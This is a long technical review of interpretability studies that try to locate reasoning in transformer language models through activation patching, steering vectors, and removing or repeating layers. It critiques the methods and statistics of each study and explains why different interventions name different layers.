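Patching errors are easy to miss because the model still produces plausible numbers. Marín also found that the patching code could clash with a software library's own code for recording activations, sometimes producing invalid values without an error message. Rana (2026) reports that in the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, each patch reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed. The corrected version starts every patch from a fresh run and confirms that patching nothing leaves the output unchanged.

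A patch that copies from the wrong layer would pass that check. A researcher can catch this error by copying a run's own activation back into the same layer and position, which should leave the output unchanged. To confirm that the patch has any effect, the researcher can copy the donor's state after the last layer at the final position, which must reproduce the donor's next-token probabilities.

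Even a valid null at every single layer would not show that the processing is spread over many layers, as Marín acknowledges. A patch at one layer could also miss a localised mechanism. Marín lists several further tests:

- Patch several consecutive layers together.
- Change identified directions or subspaces instead of the whole state.
- Replace a component's activation with its value from another input, which is known as resample ablation.
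- Repeat the experiment with the corrected patch, including on StableLM-2.
- Force the model to process an unrelated word, to separate the rejection of a false answer from the effect of processing any forced word.
- Measure which answer the model prefers before it receives either one.

In the first test, as in StateSwap, the last of several whole-state patches at one position overwrites the others. Testing a group of layers would therefore require patching what each layer adds to the residual stream.

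### Information at other token positions

Rana's experiment shows how a valid patch can have no effect in more than half of a model's layers. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers but prohibited the most natural word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model broke this rule on half of the 250 prompts in the patching test. The donor run used the same question without the prohibition, and Rana copied its activation only at the last token before the answer.

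The table shows the average change in the probability of the forbidden word, in percentage points.

| Patched layers | Model had obeyed the rule | Model had broken the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 1 either way | Less than 1 either way |
| 18–19 | +1 to +3 | −1 to 0 |
| 20–23 | +1 to +6 | −5 to −14 |
| 24–25 | +2 to +7 | −14 to −15 |
| 26–27 | +24 to +38 | −11 to −14 |

Although the patch had no effect at layers 0–17, these layers may have done essential processing of the prohibition at the positions of the words "Do not use", which this patch did not test. Those words come earlier in the prompt, where the patch leaves activations unchanged. After a patch at layer 17, the last token can still attend to them in the ten remaining layers. Rana gives the same explanation.

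The large effect at layer 27 is also less informative than it looks. Layer 27 is the last layer so, as in StateSwap, the 38-point increase is just the average difference between the two prompts.

How early the effect appears is more informative. When the model obeyed the rule, patching layer 24 or 25 produced at most 7 of the eventual 38 points. The last two layers must therefore have restored most of the suppression, presumably by reading the prohibition at other positions. When the model broke the rule, patching layer 24 already had the full effect.

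Removing the prohibition also made the forbidden word more likely in the group where the model had obeyed and less likely in the group where it had not. This suggests that naming the word had sometimes made the model more likely to use it, although part of the difference comes from sorting the prompts by whether the word appeared. An average over all 250 prompts would be slightly negative at layers 24–25 and positive at layers 26–27, and would hide how consistently each group responded.

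### Answers that depend on many positions at once

A patch at one position can also fail because each position contributes only a small part of the answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. The model splits each row's features into blocks, gives each block its own vector, and adds one more block for the value it predicts.

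The researchers patched one block at a time, replacing the output of the attention between blocks in a single layer. In the first of two artificial tables, the value to predict was a × b + c, and b was corrupted in the recipient run. Patching the block labelled b recovered more than 100% of the change in the prediction in the early layers. Patching the block for the predicted value recovered almost nothing in the early layers but about 100% at layer 17, the last of the model's 18. The patches therefore traced the information from the input to the output.

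In the second table, the value to predict was the square of the sum of 50 features. Patching any single feature block recovered almost nothing at any layer. Gupta and colleagues explain that the model has to combine all 50 features before squaring the sum, so no single block contains enough of the answer.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. When the researchers tested attention heads on this table, they corrupted ten features by adding 3 to each, which raises the sum by 30. Restoring one feature completely would reduce the error in the sum from 30 to 27. Because the original sum averages zero, the average error in the square of the sum would fall from 900 to 729, a recovery of 19%. If the block patches used the same corruption, each would recover even less, because a patch to one layer's attention output leaves the corrupted values in the residual stream.

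The block labels in the first table are less certain. According to the paper's appendix, the model expands the three features to seven and puts three consecutive features into each block, so the blocks cannot match a, b and c one to one. The third block, labelled c, would contain only a feature that the software adds to identify the row. That would explain why the block had almost no effect, although c accounts for half of the variance in the correct answer.

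A test of single token positions gave a null result for a simpler reason. When the model predicted one row, patching the last position recovered 100% of the change. When it predicted 64 rows at once, no single position recovered much. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the computation has no single location under these conditions. But each additional row adds its own position, so a patch at one position probably corrects only one of the 64 predictions. Even a perfect correction would recover only about 1.6% of the average change.

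### Full recovery at every layer

Gupta and colleagues also patched the entire residual stream, covering every block and row, one layer at a time. They recovered about 100% of the change at each of the 18 layers and describe this as consistent with a highly distributed representation.

The result would be the same in any network of this kind. Once every activation at a layer comes from the donor, later layers have nothing from the recipient run to use, so the rest of the computation must match the donor's. If a network did all of its useful work in layer 3, patching layer 2 would supply the donor's inputs to that work and patching layer 10 would supply its results, so recovery would be 100% in both cases.

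Full recovery at every layer is a useful check on the patching code. To locate a computation, a researcher has to patch only part of the state and find out which part is enough.

### When the donor changes the peak

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) examined how a patch's effect depends on the choice of donor. The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. Each prompt contained a short passage and a table that paired four languages with symbols, and the model had to give the symbol for the passage's language.

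The donor prompt had a passage in another language and its own table of symbols. Mazaheri copied the activations of its last twelve tokens at one layer into the recipient prompt. Suppose the recipient's passage is in Japanese, the donor's is in Swedish, and the recipient's table pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V. If the patch transfers only the language, the model should answer V on the recipient prompt, even if V appears nowhere in the donor prompt.

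Mazaheri repeated the experiment with three different assignments of donors to recipients, each with 150 pairs. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer, minus the average rate of the other two wrong answers. The last column is the share of prompts on which the model still gave its original correct answer.

| Patched layer | First assignment | Second assignment | Third assignment | Original answer kept |
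|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | −0.007 | −0.017 | −0.020 | 91–93% |
| 36 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 81% |
| 39 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 55% |
| 42 | 0.367 | 0.320 | 0.377 | 53% |
| 45 | 0.227 | 0.330 | 0.337 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 0.143 to 0.277 | 0.230 to 0.293 | 0.150 to 0.320 | 17–21% |

The effect always began around layer 36 and became large at layer 39, but its peak varied with the assignment. Layers 39 and 42 tied for highest with the first assignment, layer 45 was highest with the second, and layer 39 with the third. Mazaheri therefore names a range of layers but no peak. A study that used only the first assignment could have reported that the effect falls sharply after layer 42, which the results from the other two do not confirm.

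The choice of donor mattered even more for small components. In a second task, where the model tracked objects as they changed places, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four donor assignments. Depending on the assignment, 21, 19, 15 or 23 components had a significant effect, and only 14 had one in all four. Ten of the twelve components with inconsistent results were individual attention heads, while the effects of whole layers were more stable.

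The number of patched positions mattered too. In a test with 80 pairs, patching all twelve tokens raised the rate of the predicted answer by 0.34 relative to the other wrong answers, and patching the last four raised it by 0.125. Patching only the last token had no clear effect on the answers, although it moved the logits towards the predicted answer. A study that patched one position and counted changed answers would have reported a null result.

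### Late patches that carry a finished answer

By the last few layers, the donor run has usually computed its answer. Patching the whole state there copies this answer along with the information that led to it, so a strong effect does not show that the patched layer uses that information.

Mazaheri's experiment offers a way to detect this. In 8 of 60 pairs, the predicted answer happened to match the donor's own answer. The rates in the paper imply that the model gave that answer in 3 of the 8 pairs after a patch at layer 39, 4 at layer 48 and 7 at layer 57. Eight pairs is a small sample, but we would expect this increase if late patches carry the donor's finished answer.

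Mazaheri mainly relies on a different criterion, the share of original answers that the model keeps. When that share falls well below half, Mazaheri takes this to mean that the patch replaced the late computation rather than transferring the language. But a successful transfer also replaces the original answer, so the share would fall to zero if the patch worked perfectly.

After a patch at layer 40 of 62, Gemma-4-31B kept its original answer on only 9% to 15% of prompts, and it gave the predicted answer more often than the other wrong answers by 55 to 65 percentage points. With four possible answers, these figures imply that the model gave the predicted answer 65% to 74% of the time and each of the other two wrong answers 7% to 12% of the time. Mazaheri describes this as wholesale copying, but it looks more like a successful transfer of the language. The donor has a different table, so copying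 its finished symbol would rarely produce this pattern.

The rates of the other wrong answers are a better sign of damage. If a patch destroys the computation and the model guesses, each of the four answers should appear about 25% of the time. In Qwen, the other wrong answers approached this rate from layer 48 onwards, so part of the effect in these late layers probably reflects damage.

### Changes that later layers undo

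A patch can transfer information and still fail to change the answer, because later layers may restore what it replaced. Earlier work measured similar compensation after ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same after removing individual attention heads in several families of models, although the repair was incomplete and varied between prompts.

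This kind of compensation differs from the redundant copies in the calculated example because the later layers respond to the intervention by changing what they do.

Mazaheri used a Jacobian lens to test how long a patched value lasts in Qwen3.6-27B. The lens estimates which words an activation at a given layer would lead the model to say. After patching the last token at one layer, Mazaheri measured how far the name of the donor's language had risen in the lens's ranking of all possible words at layers 46–51.

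| Patched layer | Rise in rank, as a share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|
| 33 | 0.5% (not significant) |
| 36 | 4.5% |
| 39 | 8.7% |
| 42 | 8.8% |
| 45 | 8.9% |

When the patch was applied at layer 33, the value it inserted had disappeared by layer 46. About half of the effect survived when the patch was applied at layer 36, and nearly all of it at layer 39. Mazaheri favors the explanation that later layers reread the original passage and restore its language, much as Qwen2.5 could reread the prohibition in Rana's experiment.

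Mazaheri acknowledges that the measurements don't establish that the model restores the original language from the passage. The inserted value might also fade as later layers add other information, or it might be incompatible with the surrounding activations. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by stopping the model from attending to the passage after an early patch. If the donor's language then survived, the model must normally restore the original language from the passage. Mazaheri tried replacing the last twelve tokens of the passage instead, but this had almost no effect, probably because the rest of the passage still identified the language.

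### Effects that cancel

Components can also have opposite effects that nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues (2024), who introduced a fast approximation to patching called AtP\*, identified a version of this problem within a single component. The component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later components, and an approximate method can then miss it.

At layer 39, Mazaheri found that patching the attention output moved the lens reading towards the donor's language, while patching the MLP output moved it away by about a quarter as much. Neighbouring attention heads also had opposing effects. With one assignment of donors, the effect was +0.019 for head 15 and −0.042 for head 16. Patching both together could produce a much smaller effect than patching either alone.

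Patching many components together did not reproduce the effect of patching the whole state. Mazaheri replaced the outputs of all 14 attention parts and MLPs in layers 36–42, and the rate of the predicted answer rose by only 0.025, which is not significant. Replacing the whole residual stream at layer 42 in the same experiment raised the rate by 0.425. Unlike the 14 outputs, the whole state includes everything that earlier layers added. The replacement outputs may also have been inconsistent with one another, since each came from a run in which the earlier layers had produced different inputs.

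The lens readings did not predict these differences in behaviour. At layer 39, patching the attention output moved the reading almost as far as patching the whole state, but the whole-state patch produced the predicted answer in 29 of 80 pairs and the attention patch in only one. Measuring the information at a layer can therefore suggest that a patch worked even when the answer stays the same.

### Copying one token from a chain of thought

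A single patch can still have a large effect on a reasoning task. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems and Qwen 89.2% when prompted to reason in steps, but they solved 8.7% and 19.8% when prompted for only the final number.

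The researchers copied the activation of one token from the written reasoning into the run with the direct-answer prompt. They placed it at the same layer and always at the last position of the prompt. The model then continued writing as usual. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning, at about half of the layers.

The table shows the average success rate of a single patch in per cent.

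| Source of the patch | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| People and objects | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers used in calculations | 13.2 | 11.5 |

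Patching worked best at layer 17 in Llama, with a success rate of 32.7%, and at the last layer in Qwen, with 35.3%. Copying verbs from the reasoning worked much better than copying numbers. In Qwen, copying a number from a calculation lowered accuracy below that of the unpatched model.

The paper also reports that patching recovered the correct answer on 99.5% of problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. These figures count a problem as recovered if any of its patches worked. In Llama, a chain of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 patches. If each patch independently had a 0.2% chance of working, at least one would work on about 99% of problems. The average success rates are therefore much better evidence.

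A random-vector control on 100 problems shows that the content of the copied activation matters. When the researchers replaced the activation in each of about 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still led to the correct answer. When the replacement had a cosine of 0.5 with the original activation, 67% did.

### Does the copied activation contain the solution?

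Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the copied activations contain information for solving the task. But many patches may just make the model write out its reasoning, despite the instruction to give only a number. The patched model still has access to the whole problem, so it could then solve it without using task information from the copied activations.

The text Llama generated after the patch supports this explanation. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full chain of reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which is close to its 8.7% accuracy without a patch. Patches from verbs led to full reasoning in 30.4% of cases, while patches from numbers mostly led to a short answer. Patches from the first quarter of the chain produced full reasoning more than twice as often as patches from the last quarter.

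Qwen's results at the last layer support the same conclusion. An activation there affects only the choice of the next token, so copying it from the reasoning run just makes the model begin its answer with the word that followed the source token in the original reasoning. This raised accuracy from 19.8% to 35.3%, the highest value for any layer, even though the patch could not have given the model more of the solution than that one word.

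Patches at earlier layers may contain more information. A useful control would copy activations from the model's reasoning on a different problem, at the same layer and from a similar word. If these patches worked almost as well as the originals, they would mainly be changing how the model answers. If they worked much worse, the original patches must contain information about the particular problem.

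The same uncertainty affects the most striking result, that a patch could succeed even when the source reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. In Llama, for 205 of 211 such problems, at least one patch recovered the correct answer. The activations may have contained a solution that the model failed to use, or the model may have succeeded because each patch starts a new attempt. In one example, the original reasoning multiplied a 300-gram bag of crisps by 0.8 servings and got 240 grams. The patched model wrote out the steps again, divided by the five servings in the bag and got the correct answer, 48 grams. Sampling thousands of unpatched chains of reasoning for each problem would show how often repeated attempts alone correct the answer.

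## Steering, removing and repeating layers

Besides patching activations, researchers have tried to locate reasoning by adding a vector at a layer, removing the layer, or running it twice. Particular layers often appear important for reasoning in these experiments, but the layers differ between experiments, even when the models are closely related.

### Reasoning and answering as two modes

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write a chain of reasoning between two tags, then an answer. An exploratory project from a research mentoring programme looked for a direction that switches this model between reasoning and answering. The researchers recorded the activations of reasoning tokens and answer tokens on maths problems and computed the mean-difference direction between them at each of the 32 layers.

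The two regions were clearly separated from about layer 5 onward, and the gap between their average projections grew with depth. This gap was not standardised as Cohen's d is, so part of the growth may come from activations with larger norms in later layers. At the closing tag, the average projection abruptly changed sign. Word frequency explained little of the shift. When the researchers subtracted each token's average activation, the recomputed direction still had an average cosine of 0.88 with the original. Subject matter made more difference, since directions from maths problems resembled each other more than they resembled directions from history or philosophy.

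To test whether steering could control the mode, the researchers placed answer text in the reasoning region and reasoning text in the answer region. They then measured how much steering closed the gap between a passage's log-probability in its usual region and in the other one. Steering at the best single layer closed about 40% of the gap when it pushed towards reasoning and about 10% when it pushed towards answering. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best strength for each layer on the same prompts used for the result.

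Steering at layers 15 to 19 together changed the style more consistently. The model wrote exploratory prose in the answer region and tidy lists in the reasoning region. The researchers judged this by reading the outputs, so there is no figure to compare with the 40%. The directions at neighbouring layers are similar, so five small pushes add up to one large push by layer 19. The better result therefore doesn't show that the mode is spread over five layers. A fairer test would apply the same total push at one layer and score both interventions the same way.

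In a search for an attention head that acts as a switch, swapping the output of one head in layer 2 accounted for almost the entire shift in the final activation on short maths prompts, but the pattern disappeared on longer ones. None of these tests measured whether the model's answers were correct, so they concern how the model writes more than how well it reasons.

### One trained vector per layer

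*Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured accuracy directly and learned the direction through training. The researchers froze the model and trained one vector at one layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. They repeated this at every layer and compared the results with vectors trained at all layers together. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The steered and fine-tuned models chose each token by random sampling.

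| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No vector, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| No vector, always the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

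Steering Qwen with a vector at a single layer gave scores between 35.1% and 40.1% for 25 of its 28 layers. These scores closed 73% to 90% of the gap between the sampled base model and all-layer steering. No single layer closed the gap fully, which the researchers take as evidence that the improvement is distributed across layers.

Part of that gap has little to do with reasoning, because choosing the most probable token instead of sampling closes 37% of it in Qwen and 70% in Llama without any vector. When the researchers evaluated the single vectors without random sampling too, many matched all-layer steering. They conclude that one vector can reach the right mechanisms but cannot make the model's choices certain enough. In Llama, vectors at layers 8–15 worked best, beating the unsteered model's 21.5% by 1.6 to 3.2 points even though the steered model still sampled at random.

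Qwen's layers 23 and 24 were exceptions, with scores of only about 21%. The researchers traced the low scores to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which rescales the activation before it enters the attention part. When they inserted the layer-24 vector just after this step, it worked as well as the vector at layer 25. The low scores came from how the normalisation step changed the vector's effect, so they are little evidence of what layers 23 and 24 compute.

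### How the last two layers raise accuracy

The last layer's vector closed more than half of Qwen's gap, although there is no later layer to use it for further reasoning. The vector can only change the scores of possible next tokens. The token it favoured most was "To", as in "To solve this problem".

The effect of adding a fixed amount to a token's logit depends on how likely the token already is. Adding 2 multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 30% to 76%, but a probability of 0.01% to only 0.07%. On 256 prompts, the largest increases for "To" came at the first token of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and improved accuracy much less.

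Most of the effect of Qwen's last layer comes from a better opening word, after which the earlier layers continue the solution. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could have called the last layer a reasoning layer.

The vector at the next-to-last layer, layer 26, reached 36.9% in Qwen. It kept more than half of its gain when the researchers added it after the final layer's attention part, so most of the effect did not depend on attention. Adding the vector only to the values of one attention head supplied the rest. A head's values are the vectors that it averages across tokens, using weights that add up to 1. If the steering vector adds the same amount c to every value v_j, and the weights are a_j, the head's output becomes

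Σ a_j(v_j + c) = Σ a_j v_j + c

The head therefore adds the same constant whatever it attends to. In effect, the steering vector gives the final MLP a fixed input, and it also changes the token scores directly. At some points it made the model prefer "calculations" to "solution", which may discourage the model from finishing too early. It also made line breaks and the symbols that begin Python comments more likely. A vector trained directly at the point after attention scored 38.8%.

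The February 2026 version of the paper qualifies this account. In Llama, no single head explained the effect of the next-to-last layer, although a vector placed after attention could again match it. The new version also shows that, as the changes caused by vectors from earlier layers pass through the network, they spread into other directions and become nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. Vectors at different depths therefore don't simply insert the same signal at different points.

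Tests on pairs of separately trained vectors support this. The 2025 version reports that in Qwen, vectors from neighbouring layers often interfered with each other, while vectors from layers further apart often helped each other. Combining the layer 25 vector with the one from layer 14 or 16 almost matched the accuracy of steering all layers. In Llama, many pairs had no benefit or did harm.

Successful steering at one layer is weak evidence that a model reasons there when the same method succeeds at 24 other layers. The residual stream carries a change made at layer 5 to all later layers, and training can use whichever route leads to more correct answers. A localised mechanism remains possible, because vectors at many depths could all act through the same later layer, but success at one layer cannot identify that mechanism.

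### Removing a layer

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero, so the residual stream passed through that layer unchanged. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model and versions trained further on instructions, on another model's reasoning, or by reinforcement learning.

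Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, reduced accuracy the most on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500, by 60% to 80% of the original accuracy. The same layers stood out in most versions of each model and at different levels of difficulty, which suggests that pretraining fixed their role. In Llama, the drop at layer 18 came almost entirely from the MLP, whereas both attention and the MLP mattered at layer 15 and at Qwen's layer 23.

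The researchers used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, as a comparison task. No layer stood out on it, and the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. This baseline matters because removing a layer can break processing that every task needs. For example, removing layer 1 in Qwen, or either of the first two layers in Llama, left the models unable to write coherent text, so these layers would look essential for reasoning if maths accuracy were the only measure.

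One weakness of the comparison with TriviaQA, however, is that a maths solution contains many steps, and one error can spoil it. If removing a layer caused an error in 15% of steps of any kind, accuracy would fall by 15% on one-step questions and by 73% (1 − 0.85⁸) on eight-step problems. The same general damage would therefore look much worse on maths than on trivia. The TriviaQA scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted if the correct name appeared anywhere in it. A better comparison would match the number of steps, using either multi-step recall tasks or single calculations.

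The sample answers suggest that the critical layers may matter for arithmetic in particular. One problem is to find how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still made a sensible plan and correctly found a rate of 0.4 pages a minute, but then calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also kept its plan but calculated 20 / 8 as 4 instead of 2.5. These are single examples, one from each model.

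Nepal and colleagues also clustered the activations of a long prompt's tokens at each layer and measured how closely the clusters matched those at the first layer. On maths, the match fell sharply at layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. On TriviaQA, it stayed high throughout. The researchers suggest that the critical layers combine different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They call this analysis exploratory, since it used one prompt per task, and trivia questions may simply contain fewer kinds of token to combine.

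### Effect sizes and removal in the same model

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* used both effect sizes and removal to study Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. At each layer, the researchers computed Cohen's d for properties such as the length of the activation and how widely attention spreads, rather than for a projection onto a direction.

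The results are inconsistent about where the reasoning layers are. According to the text, reasoning is concentrated in layers 17–27, and layers 0–6 mainly support recall. But the table of layers with a consistent preference lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and it assigns layers 17, 19 and 25, all within the 17–27 range, to recall.

Differences between the prompts may explain some of the preferences. One recall question asks for the capital of France, while the matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt is much longer, so attention can spread over more tokens. It also contains the answer, so the model could copy "Europe" instead of inferring it.

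In the removal test, disabling the layers, heads and neurons selected for reasoning lowered accuracy by 14% on reasoning questions and 3% on recall questions. Disabling those selected for recall lowered it by 2% and 15%, respectively. Control removals of equal size lowered accuracy by 2% on each task. But if these are percentage points on the 30 questions of each type, 14% is only about four questions. If four answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, an exact sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. The test also disabled layers together with individual heads and neurons, so even a large effect could not show which of the two lists of layers is correct.

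### Removing components from the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used interactions between attention heads to locate reasoning. They recorded the length of each head's output at every generated token and compared the heads in pairs. A composition score measured information available only from both heads together, and still only from both at the next token. A preservation score measured information available from each head on its own. Heads with a high composition score relative to their preservation score were most common in the middle layers, although the pattern varied between models and was more scattered in Llama and Gemma.

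The middle layers also added the most information about simple rules that carried over to new words. The test sequences followed patterns such as ABBA, with words like "cat dog dog cat" in one set and "oil pig pig oil" in another. A probe trained on what a single layer added to the residual stream for the first set best identified the pattern in the second set when that layer was in the middle of the model. This method comes closer to locating a computation than an ordinary layer profile does, because it excludes most of what earlier layers had already added.

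For the removal test, the researchers ranked the heads of Gemma-3-12B-IT and disabled more and more of them in three orders. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they started with the composition heads, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they started with the preservation heads. Because the random order draws heads from other depths, it cannot separate the effect of a high composition score from the effect of being in the middle of the network. Random heads from the same layers as the composition heads would be a better comparison, and a factual task would show whether the loss was specific to reasoning.

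The tests on whole layers measured something else. After removing a source layer s, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much a later layer l changed its addition to the residual stream:

D(s, l) = |Δ_l − Δ'_l| / |Δ_l|

Here Δ_l is the later layer's normal addition and Δ'_l is its addition after the removal. Skipping the middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances, even when the researchers skipped them only while the model read the prompt. This shows that later layers depend on the middle layers, but not that correct answers depend on them. The measure also gives higher scores to layers that write long vectors. If a source layer's contribution is small and the later layer responds linearly, doubling the contribution's length doubles the disturbance, whatever the contribution contains. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to length.

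### Running layers twice

A researcher can also repeat a block of layers by sending the activations through it a second time, without training or any new weights. The developer David Ng reported that repeating a seven-layer block from the middle of Qwen2-72B improved the model's benchmark scores. Finding such blocks normally means testing many candidates, so Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tried to predict them from activations.

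CircuitProbe uses a stability score to find early layers where the size of the change from layer to layer has settled after large swings. It uses an anomaly score to find layers that change the activations unusually strongly and differently for different inputs. In nine models, the stability score was highest for blocks at roughly 10% to 25% of the network's depth, and the anomaly score was highest for blocks at 85% to 100%. Panuganti calls both kinds of block reasoning circuits.

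The pattern is weaker evidence about reasoning than this name suggests. Transformers often change activations sharply in their first and last layers, so scores of this kind will tend to show an early and a late block in any model. The predicted starting layer also stayed the same when the sample texts contained no reasoning. Panuganti regards this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the method does not use any difference between reasoning and other text.

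Only repeating a block of layers can show that it helps. Panuganti tested ten blocks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Repeating layers 3–5 kept a perfect score on a small reasoning test and improved the maths score by 5.6%. Repeating layers 8–10 lowered the reasoning score to 94.1%. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, repeating layers 2–4 raised the reasoning score from 29.4% to 70.6%, but repeating layers 2–6 lowered it.

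All of these reasoning scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test had only 17 questions. The drop to 94.1% would then be one wrong answer, and the gain in Mistral would be seven more correct answers. The paper's list of predictions also gives layers 6–10 as an early block for Qwen2.5-7B, but this block was not among those reported for the instruction-tuned version. This matters because Panuganti argues that further training leaves the blocks in place.

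The paper reports that moving a block by even one layer can remove the benefit, yet it counts predictions within two layers of the best block as successful. If the boundaries are that sharp, a prediction counted as successful could miss the benefit completely.

A broader benchmark of 250 questions, mostly maths and logic, gave smaller effects:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with a repeated block | Change in correct answers |
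|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Panuganti concludes that repeating layers helps small models and harms models with 7 billion parameters or more. The gain in TinyLlama is too large to be chance, but the evidence of harm comes from two models, one of which got only four fewer answers right. Mistral's loss of 14 correct answers is significant at the 95% level if fewer than about 51 answers changed between right and wrong. Ng's result in a model with 72 billion parameters also contradicts a simple rule based on size.

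The format of the answers may also have affected the scores. Before any layers were repeated, the 1.5B model did better than both the 3B and the 7B model from the same family, although larger models normally do better on such questions. If so, repeating layers could change accuracy by changing how the model presents its answers. Mistral gained on the small test and lost on the large one, and Panuganti attributes the loss partly to worse formatting and instruction following.

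### Why the named depths differ

The clearest disagreements are between closely related models with the same number of layers. The first five rows below concern 28-layer Qwen models, and the next three concern 32-layer Llama models.

| Study | Intervention | Model | Task | Layers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Swapping whole states | Qwen-2.5-7B | Multiple-choice questions | 11–20 |
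| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | One trained vector | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six maths benchmarks | 14 and 16 (best) |
| Nepal and colleagues | Removing a layer | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | 23 |
| *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* | Removing selected components | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Language puzzles and short inferences | 17–27 in the text; 1, 2 and 18 in the table |
| Panuganti | Repeating a block | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Small reasoning test and maths | 3–5 |
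| Project on reasoning and answering | Steering several layers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Style of maths answers | 15–19 |
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | One trained vector | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Six maths benchmarks | 9 and 12 (best) |
| Nepal and colleagues | Removing a layer | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500 | 15 and 18 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Removing attention heads | Gemma-3-12B-IT | GSM8K | Middle layers |

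Some of the variation comes from the tasks and from small samples. But the interventions would single out different layers even with perfect data, because they measure different properties. For example, suppose the activation is a single number that is 1 below its ideal value when it enters a layer, and the error is its distance from that value after the layer. The last column gives the share of an earlier steering push that remains after the layer.

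| What the layer does | Error if removed | Normal error | Error if repeated | Push that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds exactly 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (too high) | 100% |
| Moves the number all the way to the ideal value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moves the number halfway to the ideal value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

Removing the layer leaves an error of 1 in every case. Repeating it makes the result worse in the first row, has no effect in the second, and improves the result in the third. Repetition helps only when a second pass can continue the progress made by the first. Steering works best before a layer that passes the push on and worst before one that corrects it, even though both layers contribute equally to the normal result.

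Steering, removing and repeating the same layer can give very different results, as layer 23 in the Qwen models shows. Removing it damaged maths performance more than removing any other layer outside the earliest part of the network. Repeating layers 23–25 left the score on Panuganti's small reasoning test at 100% but lowered the maths score by 33.1%. Of the 28 trained steering vectors, the one at layer 23 was the least effective. These experiments used three variants of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive. Layer 23 may make a specific change needed for calculation, so that skipping or repeating it does harm, while a normalisation step just after it weakens steering.

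### Finding a location and choosing where to edit

Earlier work on stored facts had found the same problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing a layer. Causal tracing, a form of whole-state patching, corrupts the words that name a subject, then restores one activation at a time to see which one recovers the model's knowledge of a fact. Model editing changes a layer's weights so that the model gives a new fact in place of the old one.

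Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to particular layers gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit, though one would expect edits to work best in those layers. In one of several variants of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the layer's position in the network still predicted success far better.

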